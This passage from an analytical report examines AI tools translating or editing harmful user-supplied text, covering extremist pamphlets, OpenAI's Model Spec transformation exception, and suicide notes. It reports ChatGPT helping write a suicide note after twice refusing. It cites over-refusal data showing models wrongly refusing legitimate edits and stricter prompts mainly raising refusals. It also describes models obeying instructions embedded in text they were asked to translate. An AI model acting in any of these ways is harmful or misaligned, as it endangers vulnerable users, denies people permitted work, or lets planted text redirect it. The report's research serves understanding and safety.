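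Adoption may have sped up since then. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes younger supporters embracing AI-generated content. A small group without volunteer translators could also gain far more from an AI tool than ISKP does, so the argument that transforming existing text adds little risk is weaker for such groups.

The industry has responded partly by pooling knowledge. GIFCT (2025), a counter-terrorism forum that technology companies founded, brought together 40 researchers, practitioners, company representatives and UN participants to review cases of extremists using generative AI, and also consulted companies that offer such tools. Meanwhile, social media platforms have made deep cuts to content moderation, according to 404 Media, so fewer people may be left to catch a translated pamphlet once someone posts it.

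Blocking extremist text in translation tools would also affect people working to prevent extremism. The OSCE's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that they could use AI to summarise and translate extremist material from several platforms and spot new trends.

### A suicide note that ChatGPT edited or wrote

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend found months of conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop, in which it played a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described them in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Reiley wrote that the note Rottenberg left her parents had not sounded like her because she had asked ChatGPT to improve it.

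Reiley also gave the nearly 1,800-page log to the US broadcaster NPR. NPR's account, in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), differs in reporting that ChatGPT refused to write the note the first two times Rottenberg asked, then wrote it the third time. That would be writing new content rather than transforming existing text. Both accounts could be true if she supplied a draft at one point and asked for a new version at another. Either way, ChatGPT gave help that it had previously refused.

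Tests that give a chatbot one message at a time would not detect this kind of failure. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers who studied chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts acknowledged that they had not tried back-and-forth conversations.

Rottenberg had created the Harry persona with a prompt that told ChatGPT not to refer her to mental health professionals or outside resources, according to WKBW, a Buffalo, New York, television station. ChatGPT still recommended professional help and 988, the US crisis line, but it complied with her request for help with the note.

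This is the best-documented case of its kind, because NPR saw the log and showed it to an outside psychologist. OpenAI called the situation "heartbreaking" and, in the replies NPR quotes, did not dispute the account. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, so they have not brought the log before a court.

### Why editing a note is a different failure

Improving a propaganda pamphlet makes it more dangerous to other people. A suicide note usually contains nothing a stranger could misuse. The danger is to the user who supplied it, and because that danger exists before any editing, better prose does little to change it. A tool that only returns a well-edited note completes the task but does not respond to the sign that the user needs help.

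Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot "was responding to Sophie's request" and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had begun that morning and what had happened just before. Such questions help a therapist learn what triggers the thoughts.

Editing can also hide distress from people who might otherwise notice it. Reiley believes that ChatGPT catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst and pretend she was doing better than she was. If someone asks a tool to make a despairing message to a friend sound more cheerful, a good edit could leave the friend with less reason to call.

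In an anonymous essay, a software engineer described getting a very different response when she showed ChatGPT her suicide note after deciding to end her life. ChatGPT drew on their earlier conversations to argue against each of her reasons for dying, and she credits it with saving her life. The social worker Stacey Freedenthal recounts the essay in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025).

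An anonymous testimonial is weak evidence, and Freedenthal warns that at least one viral story about ChatGPT saving a life was a hoax. If the account is accurate, it shows that a chatbot can treat a suicide note as a sign of danger. The responses may have differed partly because the woman showed ChatGPT her note, whereas Rottenberg asked for edits to hers.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that he told ChatGPT he did not want them to think they had done something wrong, and that it offered to help him write them a letter. On this account, ChatGPT suggested the letter and he had supplied no text, so the alleged failure is an offer of new content rather than an edit. The complaint quotes the exchange but dates the offer inconsistently, to five days before his death in one passage and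 about a day before in another.

His parents also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since ChatGPT already refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books. If the figures are right, the software detected signs of danger but nothing intervened, even though 23 messages would have met a 90% threshold.

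OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal (2025). IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI also blamed "misuse". These replies do not rule out the alleged offer, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line at one point and help with a note at another, as in Rottenberg's log.

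According to OpenAI, a court has since coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. That could eventually let judges or juries test such allegations against fuller evidence.

### What OpenAI changed

Reiley says in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note* that help with a note "could be programmed out", so that the chatbot replies that it cannot do that. Such a rule would have to hold when the user asks again, and it could do harm if the refusal ended the conversation. Freedenthal worries that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy and can feel like rejection to someone who has worked up the nerve to mention it. A chatbot could refuse to edit the note but still ask about the person who wrote it.

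OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, even in fiction, and would notify parents or authorities if a child revealed suicidal thoughts. In December 2025, Freedenthal wrote that these safeguards did not yet apply to adults, so they would not have covered Rottenberg.

In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact. It works in several steps:

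1. The user names someone, who has to agree to be the contact.
2. If the user talks about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT warns that OpenAI may notify that person and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation.
4. If the team finds a serious safety concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason but no chat details.

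Unlike a refusal alone, Trusted Contact can bring in another person. But someone who wants to hide their distress may never turn it on. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, also told NPR that nothing stops a person from using a different account. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but shared no figures.

OpenAI says it also trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of risk and to refuse requests for harmful information. The statements NPR quotes do not mention suicide notes. A rule about harmful information might not cover these notes, because a note can show that its writer is in danger without containing such information.

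### How common this is, and whether refusing would have helped

OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million users that NPR cites, this would be 1.35 million people. Some of them may ask for help with a suicide note, but the estimate does not show how many.

Published cases are a poor guide because they are discovered by chance. Rottenberg's parents learned about Harry only because her friend thought to check one more thing on her laptop, and other families may never look. The public is also unlikely to hear about a person who pasted in a note, was refused and then called a friend, unless that person writes about it.

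It is also unclear whether refusing would have changed the outcome. Rottenberg could have written the note without help. Reiley says a human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had her daughter committed, but that nobody can know whether this would have saved her. Refusing to help with propaganda would probably make little difference to a supporter who could use volunteers, a dedicated translation system or an open-source tool instead.

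AI companies could learn more by using their logs to compare what users typed after ChatGPT edited a suicide note, refused to edit it, or asked how they were feeling. But someone who stopped typing might have gone to find help or might have been in greater danger, and companies couldn't tell which from the logs.

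## The rule that lets a model transform what the user supplies

OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule on whether a chatbot should translate the extremist pamphlet. Under this transformation exception, models should carry out certain requests on text the user has supplied, even when they would have to refuse to write the same text from scratch. The rule appears in the version dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

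### What the October 2025 text allowed

The exception covered translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving the grammar of text that the user had provided directly. It came with four conditions:

- The output could contain only material drawn from the user's own text, with no new disallowed content.
- The model could not refine dangerous details, supply missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit activities.
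- The user had to include the text itself. The model could not use a link or a title to retrieve disallowed content.
- The exception covered information and not actions, so an AI agent could not do something forbidden because the user had called it a "translation".

A user could therefore paste in the pamphlet and ask for a French version, but could not send a link and ask the model to fetch and translate it. This makes sense if the reason for helping is that the user already has the text, since sending a link doesn't show that she has it. A browser's "translate this page" button is harder to classify, because the browser supplies the text when the user clicks. The Model Spec sometimes uses "user" as shorthand for "user or developer", so text sent by the browser would probably count as supplied by the user.

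How far the exception reached depended on the type of content.

| Category | Examples | When a model could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, even when transforming supplied text |
| Restricted | Detailed steps for making weapons or drugs; private personal data | Only when transforming supplied text |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore, extremist praise, hateful content | In suitable contexts, such as education or news, or when transforming supplied text |

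Under the middle row, the model would refuse a historian who asked for a wartime recipe for explosives, because the text allowed no exception for historical purposes. But it could translate the recipe if she found it in an archive and pasted it in.

The ban on sexual content involving minors was absolute, though models could still discuss abuse without graphic detail, including in personal accounts. An abuse survivor could have a non-graphic account translated. An investigator with graphic written evidence would need another tool or a human translator.

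The exception applied only to the rules on restricted and sensitive content. Models still had to follow a separate rule on self-harm, which required a supportive response when the context strongly suggested a credible risk to the user's life. That rule would therefore have covered a request like Sophie Rottenberg's to polish a suicide note, even though improving grammar was a permitted task.

OpenAI gave the exception "root" authority, its highest rank, which neither developers nor users can override. Read literally, this would stop a company from telling its own translation tool to refuse extremist text, though OpenAI probably did not intend that. The bans on weapons instructions and extremist praise were also root rules, so an exception to them needed the same rank to have any effect. But OpenAI also told models to do nothing by default when two root principles conflict, which for a translation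 tool means refusing.

### From "never refuse" to a set of conditions

The rule was originally close to a blanket permission. Under the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a model "should never refuse" to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied. This applied "notwithstanding" the earlier rules on private information, self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The draft did not explicitly exclude sexual content involving minors. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, so it shows what the company was considering more than how its models behaved in May 2024.

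The draft already excluded content supplied by link or book title. It also barred the model from adding "significant, new information". This was looser than the later ban on refining dangerous details, because correcting one wrong quantity in weapons instructions adds very little information but could make the instructions work.

By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec had divided disallowed content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive categories. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, says a model may transform restricted content but not prohibited content. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it meant the section on limits to cover every reason for a model to refuse. A model that refused to translate a document merely because the subject was unpleasant would therefore have been breaking the rules.

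The 2024 draft also included a default that the model should change only what the user asked it to change when transforming text. A friendly rewrite of the medicine leaflet that replaced "24 hours" with "a day" would arguably break this default, because the user asked for a new tone and not a new limit. In a chat, the model could alert the user that the text needed other changes. When software was going to use the output directly, the model was to follow the instruction without comment. The clinic worker who clicks "Friendly" would probably be using software of this kind and see no alert.

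OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, but don't mention the exception. The September update renamed the highest level of authority from "platform" to "root". The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models should not help conceal harm. This could restrict some edits the exception would otherwise allow, such as making a teenager's despairing message to a friend sound cheerful.

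The October 2026 revision was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the guidance now follows five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged.

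This similarity makes it plausible that the exception is still in place, but it is weak evidence about any single paragraph. It remains unconfirmed whether the rule still applies and how it is worded.

Some of the reported changes could make a model more or less willing to carry out transformation tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. If earlier conversations showed that a user moderates content, a model would have a better reason to translate the pamphlet than if it had only the pamphlet. Mowshowitz reports a new note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which could make a model more cautious.

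### Two tensions in the 2025 wording

The section on disallowed content treated providing such content "in another language" the same as providing it directly, but the exception a few pages later permitted translation. Encoding raises the same problem, since the exception listed it as an acceptable task even though the section listed enciphered text as a disguise.

The two passages can be reconciled because the first stops a user from getting a forbidden recipe by asking for it in Welsh, while the second applies when the user already has the recipe. A translated pamphlet is therefore still disallowed content, but the exception permits the model to produce it.

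But treating the Arabic and French versions of a recruitment pamphlet as equivalent ignores who can read them. Even if the content is the same, a French teenager who knows no Arabic can be recruited only with the French version.

The second tension is between the exception, which allowed a model to improve the grammar of harmful text, and another root rule, which forbade "improvements to user-provided plans" for illicit behaviour. In many texts the difference is clear, since changing "they was brave" to "they were brave" corrects the grammar, while suggesting a better escape route improves a plan. But when bad grammar makes a plan hard to follow, correcting the grammar also improves the plan.

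OpenAI's rules on quoting extremists are also hard to reconcile with the exception. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 text, a user asks for a sample of propaganda, and the approved answer quotes a single antisemitic line, labels it as propaganda and explains the harm. Quoting a similar line without critical framing counts as a violation. Under the exception, however, a model could translate two pages of such lines with no framing. A translation tool could label the text as extremist material, which would help an aid worker who did not know what she had found, but a recruiter could delete the label.

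### The pamphlet, worked through the wording

Suppose the pamphlet ends with the garbled line "come friday to station when shift finish not before bring others". A user pastes in the whole pamphlet and writes only "Correct the grammar."

The user supplied the text directly, and improving grammar is a permitted task. Most of the pamphlet praises an attack, which makes that part sensitive content that a model may transform. Correcting its verbs and spelling adds no new material, so the model could return nearly two pages of more polished propaganda.

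The last line is different because it tells readers how to join the next attack. "Not before" could mean that they should not come before the shift ends, or that they should not bring others until then. An editor has to choose one meaning to produce a correct sentence. The exception forbids this because it clarifies an instruction meant for violence.

OpenAI also told models to refuse to help users who indicated illicit intent. The pamphlet shows its writer's intent, but the user could be the writer, a moderator preparing a report or a novelist. When the user's intent was unclear, models were supposed to assume the best and never ask about it to decide whether to refuse, even though knowing it would best settle the case.

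On this reading, the model should correct the praise and leave the last line unchanged. On a stricter reading, which is also defensible, the exception conflicts with OpenAI's red line against ever letting its models facilitate terrorism, so the model could refuse the whole request.

Leaving the last line ambiguous has some value for a prosecutor, because a polished version that picked one meaning would misrepresent the evidence. But a good court translator would probably add a note explaining both meanings, and under the 2025 wording that note might also count as clarifying the instruction.

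OpenAI's examples for the exception do not help with such a case. In one, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. In the other, a user wants names, class years and phone numbers extracted from an alumni directory. The 2024 draft had examples on the same two subjects. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes the new examples in the 2026 version, saying that many have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

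### The case for the exception

OpenAI gave three reasons for the rule. Transforming a text adds minimal risk if the user already has it. Many simpler tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate text. Transforming text also has many legitimate uses, including content moderation and annotation (labelling texts by category).

The first reason is that translating the pamphlet into French adds little risk compared with leaving it only in Arabic. The second is that getting the French version from ChatGPT adds little risk compared with getting it from another tool. The second can be true even if the first is false. A French pamphlet may be far more dangerous in France than an Arabic one, while a refusal by ChatGPT changes little because a dedicated translation system will translate it anyway.

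Whether a refusal does more good than harm depends heavily on what other tools are available. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50 requests to translate extremist text comes from a propagandist and the other 49 come from moderators, researchers and worried relatives. Refusing all 50 does more good than harm only if stopping the propagandist prevents more than 49 times the average harm done by refusing one of the others. Refusal prevents almost nothing if he can get an equally good translation elsewhere in a minute, but it may prevent a great deal if he needs fluent, persuasive prose in a language that other tools handle badly.

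OpenAI also doubted that a model could tell these people apart. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, how the user will use the output, or what safeguards exist outside the model. The 2025 text therefore left some misuse for the wider system to handle, which could block requests, monitor for unusual activity and respond to reports.

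### What translation, polish and automation add

The argument that the user already has the text is weakest for translation. Someone who finds weapons instructions in a language he cannot read has the file but cannot use it. Translating it is close to giving him the instructions for the first time, which the rule on information hazards was meant to prevent. Someone who can read the original gains nothing for his own use, but a translation lets him reach new readers, and the argument leaves out the risk from them.

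The argument that simpler tools can do the same job is strong for formatting and translation but weak for polishing prose. OpenAI's list of tasks that other tools can do includes spell-checking but not grammar improvement, paraphrasing or summarising, all of which the exception permitted. A spell-checker will fix the pamphlet's typing errors but not its clumsy paragraphs. Open models can fix the paragraphs too, but a person has to know how to find and run one.

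The legitimate uses also vary by task. The table gives a rough assessment of how well each of OpenAI's reasons supports each task when the text is harmful.

| Task | Does the user already have the result? | Can a simpler tool do it? | Who needs it for legitimate reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | The text, but not the label | Often | Moderators, annotators |
| Formatting | Nearly | Yes | Archivists, lawyers |
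| Translating | Only if the user reads the original language | Usually, though quality varies | Moderators, courts, police, historians |
| Summarising | Yes, in longer form | Partly | Moderators, researchers |
| Improving grammar | Yes, in worse prose | Only simple corrections | Witnesses, novelists, journalists |

The last row describes a smaller but real need. Someone reporting a threat in her second language may want help with a statement that quotes the threat word for word. A good tool would correct her sentences and leave the quotation unchanged. Restricting grammar improvement to text outside quotation marks would serve her, but it would have little effect on the author of the pamphlet, because his own words would probably not be in quotation marks.

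A group that automates the translation of 100 pamphlets into 30 languages makes 3,000 requests, and each may look like a minor case of transforming text the user already has. The 2025 text permitted "limited requests" without defining a limit. A model that sees one request at a time could not enforce a limit anyway, so software that monitors accounts has to do it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access. Losing access can stop a group from translating thousands of pamphlets through one account, but a single pamphlet would already be translated by then.

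In measuring harmful response rates, Chu and colleagues counted harmful translations against a model, but OpenAI's exception required models to produce many of the same translations. A model that followed the exception perfectly would often have scored badly on translating, summarising and polishing the 777 source texts outside the self-harm categories. Extending a harmful text is a failure by both standards, because the exception barred models from creating missing parts. The average harmful response rate of 0.268 for extending texts is therefore clearer evidence of a fault than the 0.512 for translation.

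### What human translators owe

Chu and colleagues take a stricter view because they compare models with conscientious people. They cite a code from the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say protects the law and the profession as well as the public interest. They give material on weapons production as an example of what a translator must refuse. They also expect a moral person who finds harmful material during an ordinary task to stop at once and report it.

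A professional code gives little support to the argument that another tool would do the job anyway. A translator who accepts a bomb manual can't excuse herself by saying the client would have found someone else. OpenAI's defenders could reply that the analogy is imperfect because a translator's refusal protects her own integrity as well as the public, while a rule for a tool with hundreds of millions of users should be judged by its effects.

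The requirements of the duty to protect the public interest also depend on who wants the translation. A human translator usually knows her client and can ask what the text is for. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model could not ask that question to decide whether to help. Applying the translator's duty to a tool that lacks her knowledge of the client would lead it to refuse requests she would accept.

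The law offers less support for refusing than Chu and colleagues suggest. The man they mention as convicted of supporting Al Qaeda is Tarek Mehanna, from Massachusetts, who translated material for the website At Tibyan. But prosecutors also relied on his 2004 trip to Yemen, which they said he took to find a terrorist training camp. A jury convicted him in 2011. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the verdict in 2013, finding the evidence about the trip sufficient, and did not decide whether the translations alone would have been enough.

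Civil-liberties advocates objected that translating and publishing a text is speech, which the First Amendment protects even when the text is repugnant. The US Supreme Court had upheld the ban on support given in coordination with a designated terrorist group or under its direction in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), but distinguished this from independent advocacy. Mehanna's defenders argued that he had translated on his own initiative, and that punishing him for the translations would threaten scholars and journalists who translate the same material.

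The Mehanna case is therefore weak evidence that translating extremist text is a crime in itself. Under US law, much depends on whether the translator is working with the group, which is seldom clear from a pasted pamphlet. The constitutional argument concerns what the government may punish, so OpenAI could still refuse to translate a pamphlet that Mehanna had a right to translate.

### Other approaches, and the limits of written rules

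Anthropic relies less on detailed rules. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the 2026 Model Spec has, if anything, widened the difference. A character-based approach could let a model give more weight to signs that a user is a moderator or a recruiter, but a specific rule makes it easier for users to predict the result and for outsiders to test whether the model complied.

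Microsoft aims to translate profanity faithfully, which is a standard of accuracy and gives no guidance on when to refuse. Apple lets developers choose a more permissive filter setting for transforming text, but one developer complained in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text* that the model itself still refused to summarise news articles.

OpenAI's models do not always follow its written rules. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can also teach them behaviour that conflicts with the spec. In March 2026 it released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the spec's assertions as possible. Newer models complied more often, though OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by more recent policies.

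The Model Spec also describes only the model's behavior. A translation app built on an OpenAI model adds its own hidden instructions and perhaps a filter, so a user may still get a refusal for a request that the exception allows.

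## How the model and its hidden instructions change the outcome

One translation app can translate a pamphlet into fluent French while another refuses to translate it. Filters explain some of these differences. Much of the rest comes from the kind of model a company chooses, the hidden instructions it writes and any training it adds.

### A dedicated system or an LLM

A dedicated translation system will not refuse to translate the pamphlet or reply to it, but a large LLM can translate better and adapt the text to its readers. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared NLLB, Meta's dedicated system, with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 in five languages. The smallest Gemma scored 11.6 points below NLLB on average, and the middle one was about level. The largest beat NLLB in every language, even without special instructions. With instructions about audience and purpose, it led NLLB by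 9.6 points for translation quality and 18.7 for how well the text suited its readers.

The scoring somewhat favoured the LLMs. Another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the translations and saw the instructions in every case, so NLLB could lose points for not following instructions it could not receive. Scores based on similarity to a human translation fell when the models received instructions, either because the tailored translations were less accurate or only because they used different words. The difference would matter for the medicine leaflet, because a translation adapted for an anxious patient might leave out "at once".

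LLMs may also refuse to translate some text, and these refusals can be hard to predict. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations of a standard test set, and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%. The blocked sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives and racial stereotypes. One sentence about an exploding apartment was translated from English into Polish but not into Czech. These models are old and the rates are low, but a news agency that publishes in both languages could lose a sentence from one version without noticing.

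LLMs can also refuse to edit text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that some models refused to edit people's social media posts when the posts were hateful or offensive, and it excluded these refusals from its analysis. A tool that pastes the model's output straight into a document would also need to filter out refusals, or it could replace the user's paragraph with one.

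A product can also use both kinds of model and route text between them with a safety classifier. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* describes such a setup, in which only the unsafe text went to a conventional service. This suits a moderation team, which needs all the harmful posts translated. In a public app, the same setup would send the pamphlet to the model that cannot refuse it.

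### Replying to text instead of translating it

An LLM may act on text that it was meant to translate. Suppose the leaflet included the question "What should I do if I miss a dose?" A dedicated translation system would translate the question, but an LLM might answer it, giving the patient medical advice that no pharmacist had written or checked.

In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with harmless text. They asked six models to translate, proofread, rewrite or change the style of 2,000 texts that contained questions or commands, such as maths problems and requests for computer code. An LLM judge checked whether each model had processed the text or responded to it. On average, the models did the task correctly 53% of the time for translation, 46% for proofreading, 40% for rewriting and 30% for changes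 of style.

The kind of text made an even larger difference. Models handled maths problems correctly 74% of the time, but passages followed by a question about them only 5% of the time. In most of those failures, they answered the question and discarded the passage. The output lengths support this finding, since most were under 200 tokens while the inputs averaged more than 700.

GPT-4o did worse on longer documents. It correctly translated 31% of passages containing a question when they averaged 362 tokens, but only 2% when they averaged about 3,000. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because the question in a long text comes far from the instruction to translate. Putting the instruction after the text did not solve the problem, and it cut Llama 3.1 70B's success rate in translating requests to write code from 82% to 8%.

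The researchers also told Llama 3.1 70B not to solve any question or instruction in the text and to "handle it as text". Its success rate rose from 70% to 75% for reasoning questions and from 92% to 96% for maths, but did not change for code. For passages followed by a question, it was only 13%. A sentence in the hidden instructions is therefore a weak safeguard against this fault, at least in these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

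More capable models may still have the problem. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes an "inverse scaling law", in which larger models were worse at ignoring stray instructions. Its test inserts three harmless fragments, such as a format hint or a preferred language, into text that a model has to translate, polish or otherwise process. The prompt clearly marks where the text begins and ends. In February 2026, users reported that Google Translate's Gemini-based mode sometimes responded to text instead of translating it.

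### Telling the model to check the text first

Hidden instructions can also tell the model to judge the text before working on it. Chu and colleagues, who found in their main experiment that models often translated harmful text, tested this on their 94 hateful texts. They asked six older models to translate the texts in three ways: with no mention of safety, with an instruction to skip any safety check, and with an instruction to check the text first and then think and answer step by step. People judged whether each result was harmful.

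With the check, the harmful response rate fell below 0.05 for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, or at most four harmful translations each out of 94 texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 1 to 0.277, or from all 94 texts to about 26.

Instructions to skip the check made little difference for most models. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception. Its rate of harmful translations rose by 0.234, or about 22 more translations, apparently because it had been checking some of the texts without being told to. When models did check, each one refused the texts it judged harmful and translated those it judged acceptable in more than 93.5% of cases.

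The result is less impressive for Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. In the main experiment, the classifier had found almost no harmful content in their responses to hateful texts, so they may have had little room to improve. The instruction also asked for step-by-step answers as well as a safety check, so some of the benefit may have come from letting the model reason before it translated.

A larger problem is that all 94 texts were harmful, so a model that refused every translation would have scored a perfect zero. Chu and colleagues argue that wrongful refusal does not arise in their data because the texts are so severe, though they accept that it could arise with milder material, such as an explanation of what a slur means. But a moderator may need even a severe text translated. A model can also refuse too much without a safety check. Im and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly refused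 11.78% of requests to remove the hate from a set of hateful posts.

Even instructions meant to make a translation more faithful can cause refusals. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating social media posts and similar text, Llama 3.1 8B refused more requests when it received translation guidelines, up to 8% on two of the datasets. The researchers think the instruction to preserve profanity is the likely cause. Tower, an LLM built for translation, mostly did not follow the guidelines and kept its own style. A developer who instructs such a model to preserve every number and prohibition should therefore check whether the instruction has any effect.

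### More refusals or better judgement

A safety instruction can reduce harmful output by making the model better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, or by making it refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions such as picking a suspect from a line-up.

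The method starts from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, *FA*, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is about 1.28 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. Two measures follow:

- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*), which is higher when the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately
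- *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)], which is lower when the model is readier to refuse anything

Suppose a translation tool refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones. Its developer adds a stricter instruction, and the rates rise to 95% and 18%. The table compares both results with a genuine improvement. All the figures are invented.

| | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
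|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Stricter instruction | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| Better judgement | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |

The stricter instruction leaves *d′* unchanged, so the tool is no better at recognising harmful requests and just refuses more often. If 100 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, it now refuses five more of them, along with 72 more legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are dangerous enough, but reporting only that refusals of harmful requests rose from 90% to 95% would leave out the extra refusals of legitimate ones.

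Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this method to 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of hidden instruction, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. One kind, called Transform, told the model to treat supplied text as data to classify, translate or rewrite, without following any instructions inside it. Each kind had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level, making 72 instructions. The requests stayed the same, so changes in a model's answers could be attributed to the instructions.

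The kind of instruction affected readiness to refuse (*c*) much more than judgement (*d′*). The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, were 0.286 for *c* and 0.080 for *d′*. Partial eta squared compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. It ranges from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning nothing is left unexplained.

All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the Refuse instructions than under the Answer instructions. The average *c* was 0.302 under Refuse and 0.553 under Answer. At those values, a model with the study's average *d′* of about 2.37 would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under Refuse, compared with 74% and 4% under Answer.

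More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse. The average *c* fell from 0.506 for vague instructions to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for explicit ones that also covered doubtful cases. Judgement did not improve significantly, so developers who add more safety rules may get more refusals without an improvement in accuracy.

The choice of model had far larger effects, at 0.914 on *d′* and 0.942 on *c*. Among the ten models that took the full test, *d′* ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. If both wrongly refused 10% of safe requests, the DeepSeek model would refuse about 38% of unsafe ones and Gemma about 96%. By comparison, *d′* differed by only 0.21 between the Answer and Evidence instructions, which was one of the few significant differences between kinds of instruction. On this evidence, a company that wants better judgement should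 focus on choosing a model before it rewrites the instructions.

### What the test says about translation

These results apply only loosely to translating a pamphlet. The two measures were based on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, most of which directly asked for something harmful or something that only sounded harmful. None paired a harmful document with a harmless task. Six planned comparisons tested whether an instruction produced the intended behaviour, but none of them tested Transform.

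The wording of the Transform instructions shows why such a test would be useful. One of the most detailed versions tells the model to give a safer, high-level version or refuse the unsafe part if a transformation would enable harm. That is a reasonable compromise when the user wants to build something dangerous, but a "high-level" translation of the pamphlet could leave out the sentence a moderator is looking for.

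There is little evidence on the newest models because cost limited GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28 to 30 requests each. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of which were unsafe, so a single request could change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The pattern still held, with effects of 0.215 on *c* and 0.060 on *d′*. This supports the general conclusion but is weak evidence of how well any one of the three newest models judges requests.

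A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses. It matched 18 of the 21 that the rater labelled as refusals, but only five of the 27 labelled as safe alternatives. The main calculation counts a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, so it can understate how well a model detects harmful requests when the model responds with something harmless.

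### How far the two studies conflict

Chu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise harmful text and need only a reminder to use this ability, while Gupta and Tanwisuth find that instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the fall in harmful translations in the safety-check experiment fits either explanation. The experiment measured only hits and included no harmless texts, so it has no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate *d′* or *c*.

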